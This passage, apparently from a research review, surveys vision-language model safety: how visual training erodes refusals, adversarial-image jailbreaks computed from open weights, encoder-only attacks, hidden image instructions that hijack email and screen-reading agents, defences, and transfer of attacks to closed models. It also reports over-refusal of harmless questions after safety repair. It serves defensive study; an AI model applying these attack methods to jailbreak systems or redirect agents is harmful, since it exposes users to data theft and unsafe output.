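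Lee and colleagues looked for where in the model the loss occurs. Earlier research on text-only models had found that a band of layers is largely responsible for recognising and declining malicious requests. In Llama 2 Chat, these safety layers are layers 6 to 14 of 32. Lee and colleagues gave the model harmful questions before and after visual training and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of internal values at each layer. The values were almost identical in the first layers, but their similarity fell to about 0.5 in the safety layers and about 0.2 in later layers.

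Since the upper layers changed more, this comparison alone doesn't show that changes to the safety layers weakened the model's safety. But in a further experiment, the researchers froze layers 6 to 14 during visual training, and the model lost less of its safety while still learning to handle images. Freezing layers 15 to 31, which had changed most, did not protect its safety as well. The disturbed layers therefore mostly add to the forgetting explanation by showing where the forgetting takes place. However, freezing layers 6 to 14 helped mainly with written requests and made only a modest difference when the request came with a picture.

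Developers who leave the language model frozen, as BLIP-2's did, avoid this kind of loss on written requests.

### A blank picture is enough

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) held the weights fixed and varied the input. They used 1,110 harmful requests from the VLSafe dataset, each paired with a harmless photograph that wasn't needed to answer it. Another language model judged whether the replies were safe.

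| Input to LLaVA-1.5 | Unsafe answers, 7 billion parameters (%) | Unsafe answers, 13 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Request and a written caption of the photograph | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Request and a blank image | 56.9 | 38.5 |
| Request and the photograph | 61.5 | 31.8 |

Something about visual tokens themselves, rather than the content of the picture, seems to suppress refusals. A blank image does about as much damage as a photograph, and the photograph's content does little harm when given as a caption. Changes to the weights cannot by themselves explain the differences between rows, because every row in a column comes from the same weights. The effect was much smaller on a second set of prompts, made up of collected jailbreaks. The 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of these prompts when they were given alone and 21.5% when they came with a photograph.

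Liu, Shang and colleagues attribute this to a gap between the two kinds of representation. The language model learned to refuse while it processed text. Visual tokens shift its internal values away from those it had during that training, into a region where the refusals don't work reliably. To test this, they measured the shift and subtracted it while the model was running:

corrected values = values with the picture + α · (values with text alone − values with text and a meaningless picture)

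Here α sets the strength of the correction. Without any retraining, the correction reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2%, while lowering its LLaVA-Bench score from 79.2 to 77.3. The correction adds no new knowledge of what is harmful, so the ability to refuse must still have been in the weights.

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, found that the gap between visual tokens and word embeddings was already present after the first round of training, which changed only the connector. In LLaVA-1.5, the distance between visual tokens and word embeddings was more than 30 times the distance between one word embedding and another. Across five models, the size of the gap after the first round had a correlation of 0.78 with the finished model's rate of unsafe answers.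 This is weak evidence on its own, because with five models a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Their experiment is better evidence. They added a penalty to connector training:

loss = caption loss + α · average squared distance between visual tokens and text tokens

This training included no examples of refusals, yet the finished LLaVA gave up to 16.3% fewer unsafe answers, depending on the test. The experiment with blank images leaves another explanation open. LLaVA's instruction training paired pictures with helpful answers hundreds of thousands of times, so any picture could have become a cue to comply. That can't have happened in MiniGPT-4, whose developers trained only the connector and left the language model's weights unchanged, yet the method helped there too. In LLaVA, that cue may still account for part of the effect, since closing the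 gap removed only some of the unsafe answers.

A fourth explanation concerns pictures that are themselves harmful. In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that the language model has the relevant concepts, but the connector places harmful pictures too far from them. They call this risk signal dilution. They measured how closely Qwen2-VL's visual tokens resembled the embeddings of words such as "violence" and "illegal" in each layer. The resemblance was weaker for attacks that succeeded than for attacks the model refused, and the difference grew in the later layers. Their remedy strengthens the resemblance in the most suspicious 0.5% to 1% of visual tokens.

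The reported results for this remedy on one model, DeepSeek-VL, look odd. The attack success rate falls to 15.3% of its original value, to within rounding, in all 18 combinations of harm and picture type, and each rival method also has its own constant ratio. Separate measurements would normally vary more. Until somebody explains the pattern or repeats the test, the comparison of tokens is the stronger evidence for dilution. But that comparison shows only a correlation, and it can't explain why a blank image, which shows nothing harmful, has such a large effect.

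The explanations therefore mostly cover different failures. Forgetting explains why a VLM answers some harmful written requests without any picture. The gap explains why it refuses some requests as text alone but answers them when a picture is added. Dilution may explain why it fails to recognise harm that only the picture shows. A result from Zong and colleagues supports this distinction. After they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only examples of refusals, it refused every plain AdvBench request but still complied with 87% of the requests in FigStep, a test that presents harmful instructions as text inside an image.

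### Repair with 2,000 images

Zong and colleagues also showed that repairing the damage takes little data and compute. Their dataset, VLGuard, has 2,000 training images, 977 of them harmful and 1,023 harmless. For each harmful image, GPT-4V wrote one example explaining why it is harmful. For each harmless image, it wrote two: a normal question with an answer, and a harmful request with a refusal. Fine-tuning the finished model on these examples, about 3,000 in total, mixed with 5,000 ordinary ones from LLaVA's data, took less than an hour on two A100s.

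| Share of requests LLaVA-1.5-7B answered (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests about harmless pictures (VLGuard's test set) | 87.5 | 0.9 |
| Questions about harmful pictures (VLGuard's test set) | 72.6 | 0.2 |
| Harmful instructions inside an image (FigStep) | 90.4 | 0.0 |
| Harmful written questions (XSTest) | 26.5 | 6.0 |
| Harmless written questions (XSTest) | 91.2 | 80.8 |

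The last row shows that the repaired model refused about one harmless question in five, up from one in eleven before the repair. It still did better than Vicuna-7B on both halves of XSTest, where Vicuna answered 9.5% of the harmful questions and only 74.0% of the harmless ones. When Zong and colleagues left out the 5,000 ordinary examples, the repaired model refused 58% of the harmless questions. The repair also carried over to at least one kind of harm it hadn't covered, since a model fine-tuned without the privacy examples still refused all the harmful pictures in that category.

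Lee and colleagues got a less encouraging result from the same dataset. They fine-tuned their version of Llama 2 Chat on VLGuard after the visual training, apparently without adding ordinary examples. Attack success fell to 0.7% both with and without pictures, but the model refused 73.2% of XSTest's harmless questions. They had measured 68.0% for Llama 2 Chat before visual training, so the fine-tuning restored the original's excessive caution along with its safety. The average score on three tests of visual ability also dropped, from 64.3 to 42.3, almost entirely because the MME score fell from 61.2 to 2.0. A model can often get MME's yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so a score of 2.0 suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form, and is weak evidence of whether it could still interpret images.

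Mixing VLGuard into the visual training from the start avoided these drawbacks, but attacks still succeeded 44.8% of the time with written requests, compared with 3.1% with pictures. The team preferred to average the weights of two models, with 40% from the over-cautious one and 60% from one trained further on ordinary conversations about pictures. The averaged model was about as safe as the over-cautious one and nearly as capable as the other.

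A low attack success rate after such a repair can also be misleading. *Safety Mirage* (2025) found that the repaired LLaVA had partly learned to rely on single words, because the VLGuard examples happened to link some words with refusals and others with answers. The model refused harmless questions that contained certain words, and rephrasing a harmful question to begin with "What" could be enough to get an answer. The repair therefore works well against people who make no special effort to get around it, including most of the pupils in the school, but less well against someone who experiments with the wording. In Zong and colleagues' tests, adversarial images computed from the weights also still raised the rate of harmful answers, though the repaired models remained safer than the originals.

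### Whether current models still show the gap

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 and early 2024. Zong and colleagues knew of no safety dataset for VLMs before their own, but according to *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), most modern VLMs include some safety tuning.

In August 2024, open models still gave unsafe answers more often than closed ones. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open-weight VLMs and three closed ones on 400 prompts that are dangerous only when text and picture are combined, such as "Should I drink all of this?" with a photograph of bleach. People labelled all the answers. Depending on the model, between 2.5% and 14.0% of the open models' answers were unsafe, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

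The open models were also less capable, which made some of them look safer than they were. Given a photograph of dishwasher tablets and a message saying the user was about to eat what it showed, Salesforce's xGen-MM replied that it had no information about what the user was going to eat. Röttger and colleagues call such answers "safe by accident", and found that they made up 28.5% of the open models' answers on average. A more capable model of the same kind might have understood the picture and encouraged the user to eat the tablets.

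The team also rewrote every prompt as text only and gave both versions to two of the models. MiniCPM-V 2.6, an open model, gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the prompts with pictures and 2.5% of the text-only versions. GPT-4o, a closed model, had a rate of 1.0% for both. Two models are a small sample, but GPT-4o's result shows that a VLM can be as safe with pictures as without them, at least on simple prompts.

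By January 2026 the difference between open and closed models was less clear. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored five VLMs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour.

| | Weights | Text tests | Tests with pictures | Pictures, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 91.6 | 92.1 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | Open | 80.2 | 83.3 | 78.9 |
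| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 88.1 | 82.5 | 75.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Closed | 66.6 | 68.0 | 68.3 |

Doubao 1.8, which is also closed, had the lowest score on pictures under attack, at 58.7. Qwen3-VL's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is too small to mean much, but an open-weight model in second place is evidence against the idea that open VLMs are generally less safe. Qwen3-VL also scored no worse with pictures than with text. The picture and text scores come from different tests, so this is only a rough sign that its developers have dealt with the problem. The scores don't cover the newer models that OpenAI and Google have since released.

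Results are similar for VLMs that act on a user's behalf. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) planted malicious instructions in web pages, documents, videos and app screens, and measured how often nine VLMs followed them. This tests resistance to a malicious third party, not refusals of the user's own requests. Across five kinds of task, the attacks succeeded 54% to 87% of the time on the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B, 44% to 75% on GPT-5 and 31% to 58% on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The open-weight Llama-3.2-11B-Vision had lower rates than all three, from 14% to 41%. It is a small model from 2024, so some of its resistance may be accidental, with attacks failing because the model couldn't carry out the instructions.

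Both kinds of model still have some of the older weakness. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in six leading VLMs that safety training on text doesn't automatically extend to harmful intent expressed in pictures. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), in its summary of the field, still says that visual instruction tuning weakens the safety a language model inherits and that a small safety dataset is an easy way to restore it.

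Zong and colleagues compared LLaVA with the language model inside it, but none of the recent evaluations does this for Qwen3-VL, so they can't show how much safety its visual training removed or how much later training restored. The fully open Apertus models, from a Swiss project, would allow such a comparison. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project trained its own language models further on text, images and audio, then on instructions, and finally on preferred answers and, for the 8-billion-parameter version, a published charter of values. The project has published the original language models and a copy from each later stage, so anyone could send them all the same harmful requests and see where refusals weaken or recover. The results might not apply to models based on LLaVA's design, because Apertus turns pictures into entries in its vocabulary instead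 of using a connector.

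## How much easier are published weights to attack through images?

Anyone who downloads a VLM can compute its gradients exactly, which users of a closed service cannot do. This advantage is large when an attacker wants to control the model's output precisely with a normal-looking picture, and smaller when the attacker only wants the model to stop refusing.

### Why pictures are easier to optimise than words

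A pixel's red value can rise from 120 to 121, and the gradient gives the effect of that step. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because the vectors halfway between "cat" and "dog" don't correspond to any token, so nobody can type them. Someone attacking through text can use the gradient only as a hint about which words to swap, and then has to test the swaps one by one.

Small effects also add up. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose, as an invented example, that changing each number by one step in the right direction adds 0.0001 to the natural logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer. If the effects simply add, the total is about 15, which multiplies the probability by more than three million. A chance of one in ten million would become about one in three, and nobody looking at the picture would notice a difference.

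Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, write the attacker's objective as

adversarial image = the x in B that minimises −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x)

Here x is a candidate picture, and the yᵢ are texts the attacker wants to make the model more likely to write. B is the set of pictures the attacker may use, for example those that differ only slightly from a given photograph. The expression has the same form as LLaVA's training loss, but the attack changes the picture instead of the weights.

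### Text attacks and image attacks in 2023

Carlini and colleagues' text attacks made Vicuna write a toxic phrase at most 8% of the time. Their image attacks succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4 contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so the image attacks worked on the same language model on which most text attacks had failed.

The changes were small. Carlini and colleagues measured them by their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the picture. The average was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others. If they measured brightness from 0 to 1, this is equivalent to changing every number in a 224-by-224-pixel picture by between 0.2% and 1% of the full range. These figures suggest that LLaVA was three to four and a half times more vulnerable than the other models, although the paper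 says ten times. The attacks started from random noise, so they don't show how well such changes would blend into a photograph.

The toxicity test was deliberately simple. An attack succeeded if the chosen word appeared anywhere in the answer. In one text attack, Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was kidding, which counted as a success. The 100% success rate therefore means that the researchers could make the models write particular words, which is different from getting useful help with a crime. When an altered picture got one model to explain how to get away with murder, the advice was poor, but Carlini and colleagues suggest that a more competent model might do more harm.

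The difference between text and images was partly due to weak text attacks. The better of the two text attacks solved only 11% of the test cases with known solutions, or 31% when given ten times as many tokens. Carlini and colleagues predicted that stronger text attacks would succeed on models like Vicuna.

A stronger one appeared within months, and *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) compared it with its own image attacks on a version of LLaVA built from Llama 2 Chat. The image columns show the maximum change allowed to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

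| Success rate of attacks on LLaVA (%) | Text | Image, up to 4 | Image, up to 16 | Image, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 82 | 76 | 92 | 64 |
| Write an exact sentence chosen by the attacker | 13.5 | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| Send the user's message to the attacker | 0 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome | – | 0 | 10 | 85 |

For jailbreaks, the text attack came within ten percentage points of the best image attack, but images gave far more control over the exact output. The test of control somewhat understates the text attack, because an answer counted only if it matched the target exactly, and many answers contained the chosen sentence followed by a few wrong tokens. A user might still have followed a link in such an answer.

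Bailey and colleagues could make the model repeat a sentence with image changes that are hard to see, but giving it a consistent false belief (last row) took much larger ones. When pixel values could change by up to 64 steps out of 255, a quarter of the full range, the success rate was 70%. No attack in the second or third row succeeded when values could change by only one or two steps.

### One picture for many requests

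An adversarial image is more useful to an attacker if it works for many requests. Qi and colleagues computed one image from only 66 hateful sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful instructions, some on other subjects. They sampled ten answers to each instruction and judged them by hand.

| Harmful answers from MiniGPT-4 (%) | Ordinary picture | Altered by up to 16 of 255 | Altered without limit | Text attack |
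|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a group's identity | 26.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

The hateful sentences contained no advice on committing crimes, yet the slightly altered picture raised the rate of harmful answers about violence and crime by 30 percentage points. The picture evidently made the model more likely to give harmful answers in general. The text attack needed about twelve times as much computation but was less effective, and it made answers about violence less harmful. Qi and colleagues warn that better methods of searching through text could narrow this gap.

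Even without an attack, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to about half the requests in two categories, so its safeguards were weak to begin with. The version of LLaVA built from Llama 2 Chat was harder to attack. When Qi and colleagues gave it the beginnings of texts that tend to become toxic, 9.2% of its continuations were toxic with an ordinary picture and 52.3% with an adversarial one.

### Newer open models

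Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, computed one image for each of four models and tested each image with a set of harmful requests.

| Unsafe answers (%) | Request alone | With a ready-made text attack | With the model's adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9 | 26.6 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion) | 2.9 | 23.7 | 65.0 |
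| Qwen2-VL (2 billion) | 3.4 | 40.1 | 72.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 18.5 | 33.2 | 87.3 |

Without an attack, the three newer models refused far more often than LLaVA-1.5, but this gave them little protection against attacks. Phi-3.5-Vision was the safest model before it was attacked and the least safe under attack.

The table exaggerates the advantage of images over text, because the text attack was meant to work on many models, while each image was made for its target model. The rates also depend on the judge. Rahmatullaev and colleagues used Llama Guard, which rated 16.1% of Phi's answers to another set of attacks as unsafe, while a panel of models rated only 3.8% that way. A rise from 2% to 93% is too large for such disagreements to explain. The images didn't have to look like ordinary photographs, so they suit a malicious user better than a stranger trying to deceive someone.

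*Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025) describes a competition in attacking VLMs that gives a more direct estimate of what the weights add. One team combined a gradient attack with disguised wording and also tested each part separately. The disguised wording alone, which doesn't require the weights, succeeded 64.6% of the time, the gradient attack alone 72.8%, and the two together 91.6%. Access to the weights raised this team's success rate by 27 percentage points. A more skilled team without the weights might have done better than 64.6%, so the 27-point gain can't be applied to attackers in general.

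### Confusing a model is easier than controlling it

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, argue that many reported success rates combine cases where the altered picture changes the answer in some way with cases where the answer contains what the attacker wanted. They hid attacks in ordinary photographs and screenshots, asked open VLMs harmless questions about the images, and compared the answers with those for the clean versions. Of 6,615 answers, 66.4% changed noticeably. Only 50 contained anything related to the attacker's message, and two contained it word for word.

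Bailey and colleagues forced an exact sentence 99% of the time with changes of the same maximum size, but they optimised each picture directly against the model they were attacking. Liu and Lao first computed a general attack image and then used a second network to convert it into faint noise for other photographs, a step they acknowledge erases some of the message. Liu and Lao's low rate therefore shows how much precision an attacker loses by taking this shortcut, and an attacker who optimises against the exact weights might still succeed.

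BLIP-2 accounted for nearly all the unchanged answers. None of its 2,205 answers changed, even when it was one of the models used to compute the attack. Liu and Lao suggest that its low input resolution and its Q-Former may have filtered out the noise. But MiniGPT-4 also uses a Q-Former, and Carlini and colleagues and Qi and colleagues broke it with direct attacks, so a Q-Former is unlikely to be a dependable defence.

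Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, also found that making a model misdescribe a picture is much easier than making it give a chosen description. They computed changes to pictures using only each model's vision encoder. In one example, a VLM described a tank as an ambulance. Across four open models, at least 93% of the altered pictures received a description that no longer matched the original. With the smallest changes, attempts to make the description match another randomly chosen picture succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. The low rate on Phi-3.5-Vision doesn't show that the model is safe, since Rahmatullaev and colleagues got unsafe answers from it 93% of the time by using its complete weights.

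Some attacks are less effective. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about photographs from 87.4% to 76.8% with changes of up to 16 steps. With no limit on the changes, accuracy was still 51.4%. An attacker could then replace the whole photograph, so either many of the questions could be answered without it or the attack was weak. Their results for Llama 3.2 Vision are harder to use because the model scored only 42.8% in their set-up before any attack, while Meta reports 75.2%.

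### Attacks that don't need the whole model

The simplest image attacks require no gradients, so attackers can use them whether or not a model's weights are published. *FigStep* (2023), which presents the harmful request as text in an image, worked 34% of the time on GPT-4V, a closed model. A version designed to get past the service's text detector worked 70% of the time.

Developers have since made this attack much less effective. In tests on GPT-4o reported in *VERA-V* (2025), *FigStep* and a similar method had success rates close to zero, but the paper's new attack succeeded 67.75% of the time. Azulay and colleagues also found new ways to convey harmful requests through the content of pictures, without using gradients. When they expressed requests in a code made of symbols, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.9% of them in at least one of five attempts, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent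 code in text. Closed models can evidently learn to resist one kind of picture and remain vulnerable to others, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent jailbreaks through images.

An attacker may also need only the image encoder, which is a small part of the model. Many VLMs use a public encoder, and LLaVA uses CLIP with its weights unchanged. In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) computed harmless-looking pictures that CLIP represents almost identically to pictures of forbidden subjects, then paired them with vague requests. The language model receives only CLIP's output, so it cannot distinguish the two pictures. Human judges rated 87% of the attempts on LLaVA as successful, and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Each picture typically took 10 to 15 minutes to compute on one GPU.

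When Shayegani and colleagues tried to match CLIP's representation of written words instead, the success rate fell below 1%. They attribute this to the gap between CLIP's image vectors and caption vectors, which is an unintended defence here.

The encoder is also much smaller than the rest of the model, with between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models that Zini and colleagues attacked. They note that the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL share the same encoder, so an attacker can develop an attack on the small version and use it against the large one. A developer who keeps the language model private but uses a public encoder unchanged may therefore give less protection than customers expect. If the developer retrains the encoder, as the developers of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 did, the public copy no longer matches it exactly, and an attack developed on that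 copy may or may not transfer.

### Why honest users are the main victims

The man who wants to find his former partner's address would gain little from an adversarial image if he can retrain the model or download a retrained copy. With the image, he would have to alter each new photograph or attach the image as a second picture to every request. Qi and colleagues point out that a single image can spread over the internet and that people with no technical knowledge can use it, but a retrained model can spread in the same way and is more convenient to use.

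An adversarial image is more useful to the stranger who targets the woman's email assistant. Shayegani and colleagues tested a milder version of this attack, in which a third party supplies the picture and the user asks for something ordinary (a cover letter, a message about groceries or an email requesting a day off). LLaVA included the attacker's hidden content in its reply about 79% of the time, and LLaMA-Adapter V2 did so about 39% of the time. The replies otherwise did what the user had asked, so a hurried reader might send one without noticing the addition.

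Bailey and colleagues designed their attacks with screen-reading assistants in mind, which act for a user by writing commands. Whoever controls what such an assistant writes can therefore also control what it does. An attacker who buys an advertisement controls only part of the screen, so the researchers imitated this by altering a single square of the image. A square covering 7% of the image made LLaVA write the attacker's chosen sentence 95% of the time, but made it write a command that emailed the user's message to the attacker only 4% of the time. With a square covering 20%, LLaVA wrote the email command 92% of the time.

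These figures apply when the square always appears in the same place. When its position varied, the square had to cover about half the picture to force the sentence reliably, and the email command never worked even at that size. An advertisement that moves as the user scrolls would therefore be much less effective. Bailey and colleagues tested only the model's text output and did not connect the model to a real email account or browser. However, Liu and Lao's few successful attacks were mostly on screenshots and documents, where a web address or account number in the answer would not look out of place.

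Attackers can also use visible writing against agents, and this often worked on both open and closed models in the MMA-SafetyBench tests. Access to the weights also lets attackers hide their instructions. A user may notice an instruction written across a web page, but cannot see one spread over thousands of pixels in a photograph.

### Cleaning pictures and training encoders to resist

The simplest defence is to alter every picture before the model receives it. Bailey and colleagues tried adding random noise and compressing the picture as a JPEG. Attacks that relied on tiny changes were the most fragile, while the large moving squares survived both defences. Qi and colleagues tried DiffPure, which adds noise and then has an image generator restore a clean picture. With their strongest adversarial images, DiffPure reduced the share of toxic continuations from 66% to between 31% and 34%, about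 the level of an ordinary picture. It was less reliable against the faintest changes they tested, cutting the rate from 54% to between 38% and 50%, depending on the amount of noise. An attacker who knows that a service uses DiffPure could also design pictures to survive it.

Developers can instead train the vision encoder to resist attacks. In adversarial training, a program searches for the most damaging small change to each training picture, and the network learns to give the right output anyway. Progress has been slow even for image classifiers, whose task is much simpler than a VLM's. Bailey and colleagues cite a standard test with small pictures in ten categories, where an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps. The best classifier got 65.9% right under attack in October 2020 and 70.7% in August 2023. Training for resistance may also lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.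 Zini and colleagues mention earlier evidence of this trade-off.

Qi and colleagues considered adversarial training too computationally demanding for models as large as language models. Training only the encoder would take much less computation, but it would not stop some attacks. The method protects against small changes spread over a picture, while someone who controls an advertisement can completely change part of it. It also would not stop a VLM from following instructions written in a picture, because a useful encoder has to pass legible text to the language model.

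Another option is a guard model, a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs. A guard model that examines pictures can also be attacked through them. According to Fox and colleagues, Meta found that small changes to pictures raised its own guard model's error rate on harmful content from 21% to 70%. A classifier that reads only the VLM's written answer is harder to attack this way, and Azulay and colleagues found that such classifiers caught harmful answers even when the pictures had got past the input filters. They would help the woman with the email assistant less, because a command to forward her messages contains nothing that a filter for harmful text would recognise.

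## Do attacks built on open models work on closed ones?

An attack image computed on an open model endangers users of a closed service only if it also works on the service's model. Otherwise, it endangers only people who use the open model.

That depends on what the attacker wants. Researchers have found it very hard to transfer an image that makes a model answer any harmful request, but it is much easier to transfer one that makes a model describe something that isn't there.

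### Failed transfers between 40 open models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to make universal jailbreaks, single images that get a model to answer harmful requests of every kind. They used more than 40 open-weight VLMs, including 18 new ones they released. Most came from Prismatic, a family of VLMs that differ in encoder, language model and training data, so the researchers could check which shared parts help an attack transfer. They computed each image from the models' gradients, and Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

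The attacks succeeded against every target model in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had safety training. But the attack images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Changing the starting image or the set of harmful requests made no difference.

Attackers often target several models at once, hoping that an attack that works on all of them will work on others too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this by optimizing images against three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, in about as many steps as a single model needed, but failed on every model outside the group.

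They suggest that images give an attack too many options. Their 512-by-512-pixel images have roughly 10 to the power of two million possible versions. GCG, a 2023 attack that adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a written request, has only about 10 to the power of 100 possible suffixes. Suffixes computed on open models also jailbroke closed ones such as ChatGPT. With so many possible images, a program can find one that exploits eight separate weaknesses rather than a weakness the models share.

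Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable attacks are impossible, and they say a different way of computing the images might have changed the result. All their targets were open models, so the study is only indirect evidence about closed ones.

### Transfer between close relatives

The same team did get some transfer between nearly identical models. They trained four VLMs from the same encoder, language model and initial connector. The first was trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the other three on that data plus one or two other datasets. An attack image computed on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The first model scored about 87.5%.

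Further training weakened the attack's effect. A VLM trained for one pass through its data scored about 87.5% under attack. With the same image, a copy trained for three passes scored about 40%, compared with roughly 30% without an attack.

Most models in this experiment were trained in one stage, without the separate round of connector training that LLaVA uses. An attack image computed on one of these models had no effect on a model that started from the same networks but was trained in two stages.

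Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues took nine of these related models, attacked eight at once and tested the resulting image on the ninth. The score came close to the maximum for every target except the two-stage model, where the attack again had no effect.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain these results by the connector. Suppose two models give the same output for every input, but the second model's internal vectors are a rotated version of the first's. Any change to the input then affects both equally. A change δ made directly to the internal vectors does not:

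effect on the first model = w · δ

effect on the second model = w · (Qδ)

Here w is the direction in which the output is most sensitive, and Q is the rotation. If the attacker chose the best δ for the first model and Q is random, the effect on the second model is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large as on the first, where H is the number of entries in each vector, and it is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way. With 5,120 entries, as in the larger version of LLaVA, the effect is on average about 1.1% as large.

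Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation. But each VLM's connector maps images into the language model in its own way, and the team found no two connectors that produced similar vectors for the same pictures. Text doesn't pass through the connector, and text attacks could transfer within the model family where image attacks had failed. When the team computed text suffixes on pairs of Prismatic models and tried them on 14 others, success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target.

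They also fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved copies during training. The internal vectors of these copies had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks on the internal vectors of one copy consistently worked on others.

This matters for closed products that a company makes by fine-tuning an open VLM on private data. The product's weights are secret, but the open model's weights are public. An attacker who knows or guesses which open model was used can download it, fine-tune several copies on different data and develop an attack against all of them at once. If each copy cost as much as training LLaVA-1.5, about $300 by the earlier estimate, eight would cost about $2,400.

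A real product may differ from the open model it was built on by more than one change, which would make the attack harder than it was for most of Schaeffer and colleagues' models, which differed by only one. Retraining the connector from scratch might also help protect a product, but the evidence for this comes from one model trained in two stages. The attacks on that model were developed on eight others, none of them trained in two stages, and an attacker could train two-stage copies to use instead.

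### Later claims of transferable jailbreaks

Rahmatullaev and colleagues, whose images broke each of four open models, also report that their attack transfers. They computed an image on three of the models at a time and tested it on the fourth, using two versions of the attack.

| Unsafe answers from the model left out (%) | Request alone | With an image computed on the other three |
|---|---|---|
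| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.4 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5 | 31.4 to 32.2 |

Only LLaVA-1.5, which had the weakest safeguards, became clearly less safe. Even for that model, the image had less effect than the much simpler method of starting its answers with an agreeable phrase, after which 45.3% of the answers were unsafe. Llama Guard judged the answers without seeing the requests, and the study included no closed models. The study's results therefore agree with Schaeffer and colleagues' findings more than its conclusions do.

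*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case that attacks can transfer between models. Its attack, UltraBreak, combines one image computed on a single open model, Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters, with a written instruction about how to begin the answer. A classifier labels whether the model complied, based on both the request and the answer. Across five other open models, the average success rate on AdvBench's harmful requests rose from 6% without an attack to 52% with UltraBreak.

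Some of that rise comes from the written instruction. LLaVA-1.6 complied with 91% of the requests when it received the instruction without the image, and adding the image raised that by less than two percentage points. But on GLM-4.1V, which comes from an unrelated model family, compliance rose from 2% with the instruction alone to 30% with the full attack. On Qwen2.5-VL, it rose from 0.4% to 36%. In these cases a universal jailbreak did transfer, which Schaeffer and colleagues had failed to find between models that weren't closely related.

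The effect on closed models was much smaller.

| Harmful requests answered (%) | Without an attack | With UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

The first three are small, cheap models. Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of their tests, partly so that the providers wouldn't ban them. The paper doesn't test the image separately from the written instruction on any closed model, so the image may account for only part of the gains of 10 to 14 points. The attack essentially didn't transfer to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates for these two are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 requests, so GPT-5's rise is probably one extra answer.

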